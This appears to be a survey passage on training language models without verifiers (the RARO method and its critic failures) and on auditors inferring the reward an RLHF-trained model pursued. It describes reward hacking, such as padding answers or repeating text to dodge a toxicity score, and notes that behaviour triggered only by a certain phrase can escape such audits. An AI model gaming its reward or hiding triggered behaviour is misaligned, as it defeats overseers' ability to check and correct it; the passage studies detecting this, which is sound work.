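Cai and colleagues tested the method, RARO, on three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to write an expression that makes 24 from four given numbers, and the demonstrations came from GPT-5. DeepMath is a set of about 103,000 math problems. For poetry, they used about 40,000 published poems, and the score is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the original. "Verifier" in the table means reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers.

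| Task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | Best other baseline without a verifier | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | none exists |

The advantage depends on having room to reason. With only 256 tokens on Countdown, RARO scored 33.1 percent, below fine-tuning.

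After about 150 training steps, the critic declared a tie in roughly 70 percent of comparisons, but it could still help select correct answers. Using it to choose among 16 of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to each DeepMath problem in a knockout tournament raised accuracy from 57.8 to 68.4 percent. When the critic answered without reasoning, it soon declared a tie every time, and the model stopped learning. If it trained only on recent answers, the model cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, until the critic again defaulted to ties. On poetry, both players' rewards oscillated even with all the safeguards against these failures. Cai and colleagues add that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages of training, and that its written justifications don't yield a stable set of criteria.

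### Inferring what a model was trained to pursue

An auditor has a different problem, because the reward itself is the goal. Companies often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward fitted to people's judgements guides the model, with a penalty for moving away from the baseline model it started from. The auditor sees only outputs and wants to know what that reward favoured. If training reached its optimum, the reward is

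R(x, y) = β log [trained model's probability of y / baseline's probability of y] + c(x)

where β is the strength of the penalty. This is the same log ratio as in Ma and colleagues' theorem, but the baseline stays fixed, so the score doesn't vanish. The outputs leave β and c(x) open, so the reward is still only partially identifiable. It also describes only what training changed. If the baseline already flattered its users and training left that alone, R contains no sign of it.

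In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) handle the ambiguity by inferring a distribution over rewards. They trained small models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward, and collected pairs of outputs from the trained and baseline models. The candidate rewards were weighted sums of features from the model's internal representation of the text. Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and used the distribution after each round as the prior for the next.

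The distribution narrowed in every round. This shows growing confidence, but it doesn't show that the reward is right, because data can also narrow a distribution around a wrong answer when the true reward lies outside the class. The sequential procedure narrowed the distribution much more than a single round did, with similar accuracy. Bou and colleagues also report that uncertainty rose with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. Much of this follows from the choice of model, because the variance of a weighted sum grows as the features move away from their average.

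The strongest test was to train the baseline again on the inferred reward. Training on the reward from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. When trained on the first round's reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off abruptly. A reward can thus fit the recorded outputs and still fail when a model optimises it. On a second task, helpfulness, the inferred reward identified the trained model's output in only about 73 percent of pairs.

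*Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to reduce the ambiguity by building failure cases into the inference instead of treating all pairs alike. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) accept the ambiguity. They say they need only a reward that explains how training changed the model, not the exact training reward. They train a neural network to pick out the trained model's output from among several baseline outputs, and use its score as the reward. The score's correlation with the true reward was at least 0.89 in all their tests. Models trained on this score won close to half of their comparisons with the original trained models, which is good evidence of similar behaviour, but two models can behave alike under different rewards.

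Beigi and colleagues then split the score into interpretable features and look for "reward hacking", where a model earns a high reward without doing the task well, for example by padding its answers. They flag features that contribute unusually heavily to the score in known examples of hacking. They detected hacked outputs with over 90 percent precision using these features, and training against the features reduced hacking while keeping capabilities within 3 percent of the original. But the auditor has to supply the examples, so the method is poorly suited to finding kinds of hacking that nobody has noticed yet.

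Both studies checked their inferred rewards against a known reward. An auditor of an unfamiliar model can retrain a baseline and compare its behaviour with the model's, but has no known reward to check the inferred one against. The choice of reward class also limits what an audit can find. Bou and colleagues' reward depends only on the output, so it can't express an objective such as refusing dangerous requests while answering harmless ones, which requires scoring the same refusal differently depending on the request. Beigi and colleagues' reward also depends on the prompt, but if a model behaves differently only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, the outputs won't show the difference unless a test prompt contains that phrase.
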